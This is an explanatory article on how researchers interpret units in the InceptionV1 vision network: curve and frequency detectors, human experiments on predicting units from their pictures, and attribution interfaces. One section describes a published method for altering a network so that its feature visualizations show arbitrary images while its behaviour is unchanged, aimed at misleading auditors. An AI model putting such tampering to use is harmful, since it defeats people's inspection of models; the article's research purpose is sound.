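Olah and his collaborators suspected that some families were real, but they described many others as "categories of convenience" and had low confidence in some. They didn't claim that the network itself is organized into these families. They had spent only a few minutes on many of the units, while a few later got an article to themselves. Some units in mixed3b didn't fit into any family, including several that seemed to be partway to detecting parts of animals but still responded to many other things.

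A description can also go wrong by naming something that is only correlated with what the unit detects. One automatic labelling method compares where a unit is active with the regions that people have marked in photographs, and gives the unit the label whose regions overlap best with its activity. The method labelled 3b:372 "cat", but judging by the unit's pictures, it detects whiskers pointing left. Cats have whiskers, which explains the correlation, but anyone who relied on the label would expect the unit to respond to a cat seen from behind.

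In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that his team understood about 80% of early vision and about 3,000 units "quite well" out of roughly 10,000. It is hard to say what share of InceptionV1 those 3,000 units represent, because Olah didn't explain how he reached 10,000 and Devkar's catalogue of the network has only 5,804 units. Either way, the team understood the layers near the input far more completely than the later ones.

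### High-low frequency detectors

OpenAI credits fast browsing with the discovery of the high-low frequency detectors, a group of fifteen units in mixed3a. Each unit responds to fine texture on one side and smooth or blurred texture on the other, with the boundary between them at its own angle.

"Boundary detectors" would be too narrow a label for high-low frequency detectors, although it fits many of the photographs that excite them. Those photographs show a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the units also respond to the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark, where no object ends.

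Schubert and his co-authors found from the weights that all fifteen detectors draw on the same two groups of earlier units, one detecting fine texture and the other coarse texture. Neither group has a preferred angle. This supports the explanation that each detector gets its angle by placing the two groups on opposite sides of its window, rather than by combining earlier units that already have an angle.

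To check that the groups weren't just an impression, they approximated the weights as

W_k,j(dx, dy) ≈ H_j · s_k(dx, dy) + L_j · t_k(dx, dy)

where *j* is an earlier unit and *k* is one of the fifteen detectors. The lists H and L say how much each earlier unit belongs to each group, and can't contain negative numbers. The spatial patterns s and t, which differ between detectors, can. Nothing in this calculation mentions frequency. Yet the synthetic image for H was a generic fine texture and the one for L a generic coarse one. Drawn patterns confirmed it: the first group responded to high frequencies and the second to low frequencies, mostly regardless of angle. Where the first group excites a detector, the second inhibits it.

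InceptionV1 passes its signals through a few intermediate units at this point, and this bottleneck alone could make the weights fall into a few neat groups. But similar groups appeared in networks without the bottleneck.

The next layer uses these detectors to find boundaries between objects. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest connections to them, eight help to detect boundaries. Unit 3b:345, which detects vertical boundaries, responds to a change of texture across a vertical line, whichever side has the finer texture. Some connections are negative, and these can reduce the response of a unit that detects unbroken objects when a boundary runs through the object.

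### Curve detectors

OpenAI's team studied the ten curve detectors in mixed3b most closely. These units respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The team excluded units that detect shapes made from curves, such as circles, spirals and S-shapes.

The synthetic images for curve detectors always contain curves, even when the optimizer has to produce several different images. The two sides of the curve tend to have contrasting colours. The images also have short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and nobody is sure why. The lines might reflect common objects, such as wheels with spokes and clocks with marks around the rim. Responding to these lines might also help the units detect fur, or it might be a side effect of an easy way to build a curve detector.

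These units are inactive most of the time. Unit 3b:379 averages about −200 before the network replaces negative values with zero, and it is active in about 11% of cases. That would be about 86 of the 784 positions on mixed3b's 28 × 28 grid for an average photograph. Strong activations are much rarer, with frequency falling roughly exponentially as activation strength increases.

Nick Cammarata, who led the work on curves, tested the unit by sorting more than 800 image patches without seeing how strongly each had activated it. He used four categories: curves in the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves facing more than 45 degrees away, and patches with no relevant curve. The categories corresponded well to the activations: most of the patches with the strongest activations had good curves, imperfect curves were common at weaker activations, and curves facing the other way produced the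 most negative totals.

Weak activations are harder to interpret. They are so common that most patches that activate the unit at all contain no clear curve. But weak activations also have less effect on later layers, so Cammarata and his co-authors weighted each activation by its size as well as its frequency. If a unit has an activation of 10 in 9% of cases and 500 in 1%, the weak activations are nine times as common but contribute only 0.9 to the unit's average, compared with 5 from the strong ones. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's average activation.

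The remaining 45% is a lot for a supposedly pure curve detector. Cammarata and his colleagues attribute it to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. When they drew which earlier units had activated 3b:379 in the "unrelated" patches, they found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. He reported that after hundreds of images he could no longer tell subtle curves from afterimages. Their explanation is probably part of the answer, but the drawings are weaker evidence than the blind sorting. Each drawing combines activations with the unit's own weights, which are arranged in a curve, so it would tend to look like a curve whatever was in the photograph.

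The rotation test is more convincing. As someone gradually rotates a photograph that excites one curve detector, that unit's activation falls and another's rises. Together the ten units cover nearly the full circle of orientations. The largest gaps are at the top of the circle, and units that respond to curves in two different orientations help fill them. Along with the drawn curves and angles described earlier, this is good evidence that the units detect one shape in different orientations rather than ten kinds of curved object.

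The wiring also supports the claim that these units detect curves. The main inputs to a curve detector in mixed3b are line detectors and smaller, cruder curve detectors from mixed3a. The weights from an early curve detector with the same orientation form a 5×5 grid in which the positive weights lie along a curve. In effect, each short piece of curve that runs along this arc excites the later unit. An early detector for the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same arc. If the early and later detectors have close but not equal orientations, the positive weights are larger at the end of the arc where the early detector fits better.

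In a curve detector for another orientation, all the weights are rotated by the same angle, so someone who understands one of the ten detectors understands most of the other nine. In the next layer, curve detectors feed into units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, as we would expect of units that detect curves.

This evidence doesn't rule out curve detectors in InceptionV1 beyond these ten, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports some that no single unit represents.

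### The same units in other networks

If every network had its own set of detectors, a catalogue would be useful only for the models in it. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as in InceptionV1. But they called their evidence "anecdotal" because units in two networks can respond to many of the same photographs without detecting the same thing. For example, a detector of dog fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would usually respond to the same photographs. Olah and colleagues wanted a demonstration that the same units form in several networks and that the same pattern of weights connects them.

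For high-low frequency detectors, later work comes close to this. Schubert and his co-authors found individual units of this kind in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also checked the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 and found the same two groups of earlier units, one for fine texture and one for coarse. So they found both the units and the connections in AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. The version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places also has some likely candidates, so these detectors are less likely to be peculiar to models trained on ImageNet.

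Units may also group together in similar ways across models. AlexNet's first layer has two separate branches. During training, black-and-white edge detectors collected in one and colour detectors in the other. *Branch Specialization*, also part of the Circuits series, reports similar sorting in later layers and in a wide range of models.

The comparisons of curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors covered only simple units from early layers, so they don't show whether a later unit such as 4c:447 has a counterpart in ResNet. Olah also said in his talk that some models trained to play Atari games seem to mostly lack units with recognizable meanings.

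### Whether readers see what they expect to see

People readily see familiar shapes in ambiguous images, so a person who scrolls through thousands of them will be able to name many, whether or not the names describe what the units detect. In his talk, Olah asked, "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" Some researchers have argued that apparently meaningful units are often misunderstood, or that vision networks mostly rely on texture.

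High-low frequency detectors partly answer the worry that researchers see what they expect to see, because nobody expected these units before they were found. Once the family had a name, though, the researchers did have an expectation, and they needed drawn patterns to test it. Whoever draws a pattern has to choose its orientation and shape before the test, and the network's response is a number that doesn't depend on what anyone sees in an image.

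Olah tested such descriptions by changing the network and seeing whether it behaved as predicted. Over three layers, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads along two separate paths that inhibit each other, then combines them in units that respond to both. When his team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals facing right. This is stronger evidence for the description than a general drop in accuracy, because removing any useful unit might lower accuracy, but only removing a unit concerned with direction should affect one direction in particular.

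The most demanding test was to build curve detectors without any training. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set a network's weights by hand, following their account of how the original network worked. In that account, edges combine into short lines, short lines into longer lines and small curves, and those into full curves. A small program filled in around 50,000 weights for hundreds of units across five layers. The artificial units responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations much as the trained units did.

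A network built from the researchers' description of the weights detected curves, so the description is enough to produce curve detection, and the researchers are unlikely to have imagined the pattern. But the artificial units handled colour and texture less well than the originals, so the trained weights must contain something that the description left out.

The test also took months of work on ten units in an early layer. Most units in a catalogue will never be studied that closely, and a reader who opens the page of a unit in mixed4d has only the pictures and her own judgement. Researchers have since measured how reliable that judgement is in experiments with human subjects.

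## How well people can predict a unit from its pictures

Someone who understands a unit should be able to say which photographs will activate it before running the network. Researchers can test this by showing people a unit's pictures, asking about images they haven't seen, and counting correct answers. People may also guess well without the pictures, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

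utility = P(correct prediction, with explanation) − P(correct prediction, without it)

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran what they believed was the first such test on units inside a network. They used Lucid's copy of InceptionV1 and made the synthetic images with the 2017 method, so their materials closely resembled a catalogue's. In the main version, each participant saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Between the two sets were two new photographs, taken from 50,000 ImageNet photographs ranked by how strongly they activate the unit, one from near the top and one from the bottom. The participant had to pick the one that activates the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

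Ten people familiar with such networks did this for 45 units. The researchers had chosen 36 at random and nine because they looked easy to interpret. Accuracy was 82% with synthetic images, 92% with photographs and close to 50% with no reference images. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, and half of those guesses were right, then they knew the answer in 64% of trials with synthetic images and 84% with photographs. With photographs, participants also felt more confident and reached their correct answers almost four seconds faster.

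Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they did better. The test may favour photographs, because the questions were photographs too. The researchers replied that people mostly want explanations of how a network handles natural images, and this is also what most readers of a catalogue want to know.

A second experiment, with ten experts and 13 other people, covered 80 units and varied how many reference images participants saw.

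| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One that activates the unit strongly | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strong and nine weak | 72% | 91% |

A catalogue page with a single synthetic image is closest to the 64% condition. Devkar's rebuild adds ten photographs, which should help a lot. But it has no weakly activating images, and some participants said they had relied on those. Experts did no better than other participants. Accuracy was about the same for units that looked easy to interpret and for random ones, although a small difference could easily go unnoticed with so few participants.

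### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

Olah and colleagues argued that synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to activate. If so, these images should be especially useful for working out which part of a photograph matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering about a sixth of the image. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

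The units came from nine layers of InceptionV1. Fifty crowdworkers took part in each of five conditions and answered 18 questions each. Chance was again 50%, but people with no reference images got 60%. Accuracy was 67% with synthetic images and 66% to 67% with photographs or a mixture of the two. By the formula above, the utility of the synthetic images was only about seven percentage points. Someone who simply chose the copy in which the main object was more visible every time would have got about 63%.

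These results count against the causal argument, but the test has limits. A large square can cover a dog's eye and snout together, so it can't be used to distinguish an eye detector from a snout detector. One group saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, which shows almost directly what the unit detects, yet they did no better than the other groups with reference images. Some questions may have been hard even for someone who knew what the unit detected. Accuracy varied widely between units and tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

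### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks. They recruited more than 1,900 crowdworkers and kept 76,000 responses after quality checks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million web images, far more than ImageNet contains.

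With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks. None of them was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network tested with both. Zimmermann and colleagues used only photographs for the vision transformers, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches, because the standard method of making synthetic images didn't produce coherent pictures for them. That method had also been tuned mainly on InceptionV1, which may put other networks at a disadvantage, so they adjusted its most important settings automatically for each unit.

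All these accuracies are for the most extreme photographs. For two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a CLIP model, the researchers also tested people on photographs at the 99th percentile of activation. These still activate the unit strongly, since only about 12,800 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images rank higher. But accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Units that were easy in the original test were not reliably easy in this one. So a person who can recognize a unit's top photographs may still be unable to predict its response to most images.

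### A score that needs no participants

Testing every unit of InceptionV1 in this way would cost around $25,000, by the same team's estimate. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, published in 2024, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, an image-similarity model fine-tuned on human judgements. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a question photograph q and a set of reference images E. If plus signs mark strongly activating images and minus signs weakly activating ones, the program's probability of answering correctly is

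p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and α sets how confident the program is. Suppose that the strong photograph has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and that the weak photograph has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The differences are 0.3 and −0.1, so the part in braces is 0.4. If α were 6, p would be about 92%. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such questions.

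The researchers set α using only 5% of the units that people had already rated. Across all the rated units, the scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy. Even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82, because the human data were noisy. The researchers then tested 236 new participants on units that nobody had rated, choosing the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest from each of InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. For InceptionV1, the high-scoring units averaged 0.99 and the low-scoring units 0.63, and people's accuracy was close to the average score in both groups. So a catalogue of this network contains some units that nearly everyone can predict, at least for extreme photographs, and others whose pictures barely help.

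The method made it possible to score over 70 million units in 835 networks, and the more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies the same score to four networks trained on ImageNet and to neurons in the visual cortex.

A high score doesn't mean that a particular description of the unit is right. Someone who takes the curve detector 3b:379 for a clock detector could correctly choose the photograph with a clock and never find out that the unit responds to the curve. The program could also succeed just by matching images that look alike.

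*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces automated measures of how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they show several unrelated things, and compares these measures with people's judgements. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a language model writes an explanation from captions of image patches, and the explanation is then used to simulate activations. One small model scored only 0.20 on average. The captioning may be partly responsible for the low score, because captions lose visual detail and the explanations were often generic.

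### Altering a network so that its pictures mislead

The experiments described above used ordinary networks, but Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered networks so that a unit's synthetic image was unrelated to its response to photographs.

Their first method used the fact that feature visualization starts from random noise and never looks much like a photograph at any stage. They trained a small classifier to output E = 1 for photographs and E = 0 for images produced during feature visualization. In one example, F is the activation of an existing feather unit and D that of a doughnut unit. The misleading unit A works roughly like this, where *k* is a very large number:

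A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero, A equals F, and the unit responds to feathers. During optimization, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The computer then changes the image to excite the doughnut unit and produces a picture of doughnuts.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 and could make the pictures show whatever they liked, including the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier occasionally made mistakes.

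Geirhos and colleagues' second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that stay at zero until an activation exceeds the highest value measured for photographs. The method works because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, by about a factor of ten in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. In one layer of ResNet-50, it made the synthetic images of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

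Both methods require access to the network's weights. This matters most when the company supplying a model has something to hide from an auditor, and much less for the well-known public networks in Microscope.

### What this implies for an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a similar separation in an unaltered InceptionV1. They made a synthetic image for each class and compared the activations it produced in each layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. They concluded that feature visualization doesn't explain how the network processes photographs.

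That conclusion seems too strong for a catalogue of units. The check used pictures of whole classes, while most pages in a catalogue show a unit from a middle layer. It also compared activations across a whole layer, including units that may be irrelevant to the class. A synthetic cat with odd colours and no background could excite many unusual units and still show correctly that the class depends on ears and fur. But the result does show that a synthetic image can reach a high activation through different intermediate steps than photographs do, so such an image is poor evidence about those steps.

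Suppose someone knows only the images that activate a unit most and least, along with the two activations, and has to predict the activation for any other image. The safest prediction is halfway between the two values, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error.

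The pictures that activate a unit most and least don't determine its activation for other pictures. Two units could both have a maximum activation of 10 for the same picture of a wheel and a minimum of 0 for the same blank image. For a photograph of a clock, one could have an activation of 9 and the other 1. Any single prediction based on the shared pictures would be off by at least 4 for one of the units.

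The theorem assumes that the person has only the extreme images and their values, and that the method has to work for every possible input, including noise. In practice, a reader of a catalogue usually has photographs too and is content to be right most of the time, so the theorem is consistent with the 82% accuracy in the first experiment. The theorem shows that the pictures can't be treated as proof of what an unfamiliar network does, but it doesn't establish how often they mislead.

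### The case for keeping the pictures

Researchers who use feature visualization can fairly reply that they never meant the pictures as proof. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warned in 2017 that feature visualization alone would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding", as Geirhos and colleagues note. They recommended using it alongside photographs and other methods, and Olah's later work treated descriptions of units as hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree, and recommend using the pictures to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it.

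This is a good reason to keep synthetic images on a page, but it isn't evidence that they improve predictions. In the covered-photograph test, people who saw five photographs and four synthetic images did no better than people who saw only photographs. Synthetic images may instead help by suggesting descriptions that photographs alone wouldn't, as varied ones did for the fur detector, 4a:143, but none of the experiments measured this.

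Defenders can also point out that the methods have improved since 2017. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated pictures for 100 features without knowing which method had produced them. They found the new method's pictures clearer than those from two earlier methods, including MACO (2023). However, the raters didn't have to predict any activations, and a clear picture may still be inaccurate.

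### Where the tests stand in 2026

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found that people can score above chance on the two-photograph test without seeing the strongly activating references. They replaced those references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, where guessing would give 50%. They could still see the weakly activating images, so they could rule out the photograph that resembled those.

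In the 2023 experiment, accuracy was 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50's advantage disappears against the new baselines, because its accuracy is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32's is about 26 points above. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiment also saw weakly activating images, so some of their 82% and 92% accuracy could come from elimination. This may help explain why the researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer. Nobody seems to have measured this baseline for InceptionV1, so it is unclear how much elimination contributed.

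Colin and colleagues designed two tests that participants could not answer by eliminating a wrong option. The tests used features found by sparse autoencoders instead of the models' original units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned list. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The analysis included 377 people and six vision transformers.

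The networks scored between 71 and 86 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the best possible click. A network trained on labelled photographs scored highest, and DINOv2, which learned without labels, scored lowest. Yet participants were most confident when they described DINOv2's features, so people can evidently find a feature clear even when they have misunderstood it.

These tests are an improvement on choosing between two photographs, but their results don't apply directly to InceptionV1's units. They also presented synthetic images and photographs together, so they can't show which kind helped. The older experiments are still the best evidence on that question, and none of them found synthetic images significantly more useful than photographs.

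### Using a page in light of the experiments

A reader who wants to predict what activates a unit should rely mainly on the photographs. The synthetic image is more useful for finding alternatives to the reader's first description. If it shows something that none of the photographs contain, the reader should look into the mismatch before choosing a description. Possible reasons include a second role for the unit, an artefact of the optimization and, with weights from an untrusted source, deliberate alteration. Agreement between the image and the photographs is reassuring but doesn't rule out alteration, because people can manipulate dataset examples too, as Geirhos and colleagues point out.

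A reader can test a written description of a unit by using it to predict which photograph in each of 20 new pairs activates the unit more. A program can choose the pairs, which should include moderate activations as well as extreme ones. Someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. As a control, a colleague who has seen only another unit's page can take the same test. If the reader gets 17 right and the colleague 12, the page and description have improved accuracy by about 25 percentage points, although a gap that size between two people could be partly luck.

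Even a good result doesn't show which part of the photographs the unit responds to. To test whether a unit detects clocks or curves, the pairs should include clocks with square faces and curves that aren't part of clocks.

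## Explaining one image with the Building Blocks interfaces

A unit's page shows how one detector responds to many photographs, whereas *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the pictures of many units to explain what InceptionV1 does with one photograph. Its main example is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, and the two labels to compare are "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". The interfaces are meant to show which detectors were active, where, and how much each one contributed to each label.

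### The semantic dictionary

At any position in the photograph, a layer such as mixed4d produces hundreds of activations. Google's blog post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that a finding like "neuron 538 fired a little bit" means little even to an expert. A *semantic dictionary* replaces each unit's number with its synthetic picture and sorts the units by activation, so someone pointing at part of the puppy might see a floppy ear, a snout and some fur.

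The order can mislead, because units have different ranges. An activation of 50 might be close to one unit's maximum but ordinary for another. A dictionary also depends on the catalogue's pictures, so a misleading picture of a unit will mislead readers in every photograph that activates that unit. For units that respond to both cats and cars, Olah and his co-authors suggest showing several varied pictures, or building the dictionary from combinations of units with clearer meanings.

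### A grid of activation vectors

Four units are only a small part of an activation vector. An *activation grid* instead has one synthetic picture for the whole vector at each position. If v is the vector at one position of the photograph, the computer optimizes a new image to raise

Σ v_k · a_k

where a_k is the new image's activation for unit *k*. For the vector (5, 0, 1) from the toy car, wheels count five times as much as grass and windows don't count at all. The result should be mostly wheel with a little grass.

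Mixed4d has 196 positions, so its grid needs 196 pictures. According to *Activation Grids*, a code notebook published with the article, optimizing them separately gives a distracting result, in which some dog snouts face left and others right. The notebook's improved version builds each picture by combining a part unique to it with a part shared with the pictures for similar vectors. Each picture can still become any image, but similar vectors now tend to get similar pictures. Some of the smoothness in a finished grid therefore comes from the drawing method and isn't evidence about the network.

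The optimized pictures also don't show how strong each vector was, since (5, 0, 1) and (50, 0, 10) produce much the same picture. The article therefore scales the area of each cell by the vector's magnitude. If magnitude is the square root of the sum of squares, (5, 0, 1) has a magnitude of about 5.1 and (0, 3, 0) has 3, so the first cell would have 1.7 times the area. For the puppy photograph, the grids progress through the network's layers from simple combinations of edges to textures, and then to ears, snouts, heads and legs.

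### How much each activation added to a class

A dictionary or grid shows what the network detected, but a strong activation may have no effect on the label. To estimate the effect, the article uses *linear attribution*:

attribution of a_k(x, y) to class *c* = a_k(x, y) · ∂z_c/∂a_k(x, y)

The second factor is the gradient, which is how fast the class's logit z_c rises as the activation rises. Suppose a floppy-ear unit has an activation of 3 and a gradient of 0.2 for "Labrador retriever", and a pointed-ear unit at the same position has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of −1. Their attributions are +0.6 and −0.5, which nearly cancel out even though the floppy-ear unit is six times as active.

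An interface can sum these numbers by position or by unit. In the table below, a second position has a floppy-ear activation of 2, with the same gradient as at the first position, and a pointed-ear activation of 0.

| | Floppy-ear unit | Pointed-ear unit | Position total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Position 2 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Unit total | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

### Attribution by position

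The position totals make a heatmap, usually called a saliency map. Most saliency maps score the pixels of the input for one class. Olah and his co-authors scored positions in hidden layers instead, because a pixel's meaning depends heavily on its neighbours and changes with brightness and contrast. In a hidden layer, they could ask whether the floppy ear detected at a position mattered.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also presents attribution scores for all 1,000 classes at once. Its interface compresses the 1,000 scores at each position into a colour, so that positions supporting similar classes look alike. The colours lie over the activation grid, and readers can point at a cell to see the classes it supports most.

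These maps required a change to how the gradient passes through max pooling. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window. If a window contains 6, 5, 1 and 0, the whole gradient goes to the 6 and none to the 5, although removing the 6 would lower the output only to 5. The gradient also has the checkerboard pattern that causes problems in feature visualization. Without the change, the maps would mostly show these artifacts of the pooling layers.

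The article's remedy is to share the gradient in proportion to the activations and cancel the remaining checkerboard. The four values above then receive 6/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 0 of the gradient. Multiplying each share by its activation gives a total of about 5.2 instead of the true output of 6, so the smoother map is no longer exact even for this one layer. A programmer who had adapted the smoothing to another framework reported in a forum post, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, that it was very slow and sometimes ran out of memory.

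Later work supports the diagnosis. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) found the same checkerboards after max pooling in ResNet50, even before training, and greatly reduced them by switching to average pooling. Filtering out fine patterns in the gradient improved every gradient-based method they tried. But they scored pixels rather than hidden positions and used a different filter, so this is only indirect evidence for the article's version.

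### Attribution by unit

Totals by unit distinguish detectors that were active in the same place, which totals by position can't do. The article uses them to compare "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat". It lists the units of mixed4d that most favoured each label, and pointing at a unit shows where in the photograph it was active.

A comparison like this uses the difference between a unit's attributions to the two classes. A unit with +0.6 for "Labrador retriever" and −0.3 for "tiger cat" has net evidence of 0.9 for the Labrador. By the softmax formula, a difference of 0.9 in the logits multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by exp(0.9), or about 2.5. A unit that adds 2 to both logits looks important in either class's list alone but doesn't change this ratio.

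### Attribution between hidden layers

The formula also works with a later unit's activation in place of the logit. A reader can then click on a unit and see which earlier units contributed to it and which later units it supports. For the puppy, the reader can trace "Labrador retriever" back to a floppy-ear unit, and from there to the simpler shapes that activated it.

The toy unit that detects windows above wheels had a total of 15 for the car. Each gradient is +1 where a part belongs and −1 where it doesn't, so the wheels contribute 5 + 4 = 9 and the windows contribute 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. These attributions are exact. When the car is upside down, the unit's output and gradients are zero, so every attribution is zero too, even though the misplaced wheels and windows kept the unit inactive.

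### Fewer, larger pieces

Olah and his co-authors noted that a total for each position combines the effects of different units, and a total for each unit combines its effects across positions, but keeping every activation separate leaves far too many numbers to read. They estimated that even with one total per unit, checking the many units with small effects would take hours.

But many units are active in the same places, so a reader could treat them as one thing. To find such groups, the article arranges a layer's output as a matrix A, with a row for each position and a column for each unit, and approximates it as

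A_pk ≈ Σ_g S_pg · C_gk

Here C_gk is how much unit *k* belongs to group *g*, and S_pg is how much of group *g* is present at position *p*. The method is called non-negative matrix factorization because neither table may contain negative numbers. For example, group A could be (2, 1, 0) and group B (0, 1, 3), where the three numbers are how much the units for floppy ears, fur and whiskers belong to each group.

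| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Whiskers | Amount of A | Amount of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The bottom right is one portion of A plus two of B, which gives (2, 3, 6). Fur belongs to both groups, so the method doesn't have to assign each unit to just one animal. Grouping doesn't reduce the number of values in a matrix this small, but in mixed4c, six groups would need 6 × (196 + 512) = 4,248 numbers instead of 100,352. A reader sees them as six pictures, each a feature visualization of a row of C, and six maps, each a column of S.

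The non-negativity constraint suits activations, which are never negative. It makes the approximation less efficient, but in the authors' experience it produces groups that are more independent and more meaningful. This is probably because non-negative groups can't cancel each other out, so each one has to correspond to something in the image.

A group's attribution is the sum of the attributions of everything in it. For the puppy and kitten, the article's example code splits mixed4d into six groups, ordered here by where each is strongest, from left to right:

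| Group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | +3.75 | +3.76 | −1.20 | +0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
| Tiger cat | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | +0.68 | +1.18 | +0.77 |

The two groups furthest left provide most of the support for "Labrador retriever". The two furthest right count against it and support "tiger cat". Group 4 supports both labels about equally, so it hardly affects the choice between them.

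These groups apply to only one image, because the factorization uses only that image. In the small example, floppy ears and fur are grouped together because this dog has both. A photograph of a fur coat might have the vector (0, 3, 0), but the closest combination of the old groups is about (1.1, 0.8, 0.7), which has too little fur and includes ears and whiskers that aren't in the photograph. The article therefore calculates new groups for every image, so group 2 of one photograph doesn't correspond to group 2 of another. An activation atlas avoids this by averaging vectors from many images.

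Factorizing the activations prioritizes what the network detected, while factorizing the gradients would prioritize what could change the result, and factorizing the attributions would prioritize what produced it. The article also describes a way to make an earlier layer's groups combine into a later layer's groups, though its authors weren't confident it was the best way. *Visualizing Weights* later applied many of the same methods to weights.

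### A description of possible interfaces

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* treats these displays as a few examples of many possible interfaces. An interface consists of elements, and each element shows a type of content, such as activations or attributions, in a style, such as synthetic pictures or an ordinary chart. Each element also has a substrate, which is one or more layers and the pieces the designer has divided them into. Operations such as filtering can change what appears.

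| Interface | Pieces | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | single activations | activations | pictures of units |
| Activation grid | positions | activations | pictures of whole vectors |
| Attribution by position | positions | attributions to classes or other layers | colours over the grid |
| Attribution by unit | units | attributions to classes or other layers | pictures of units, with heatmaps |
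| Groups | combinations of positions and units | activations and attributions | pictures of groups, with heatmaps |

Changing one entry suggests a new interface. If the training photographs are also a substrate, a reader could ask which of them did most to make the floppy-ear units support "Labrador retriever". Treating the weights as a substrate could let people give feedback on how a network reaches its decisions as well as on the decisions themselves. The article warns that training on such feedback rewards a network for looking right in the interface and could produce one that misleads its users.

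This scheme is good for finding untried combinations, but it can't be used to predict which ones people will understand. The article calls its own interfaces "speculative" and reports no experiments with users.

### The authors' doubts about attribution

The article ends with two doubts about its methods. First, units may not have consistent meanings that their pictures capture, a possibility tested by the experiments in the previous section. Second, attribution may not make sense at all, since an output can depend on an interaction between activations and not on any of them separately.

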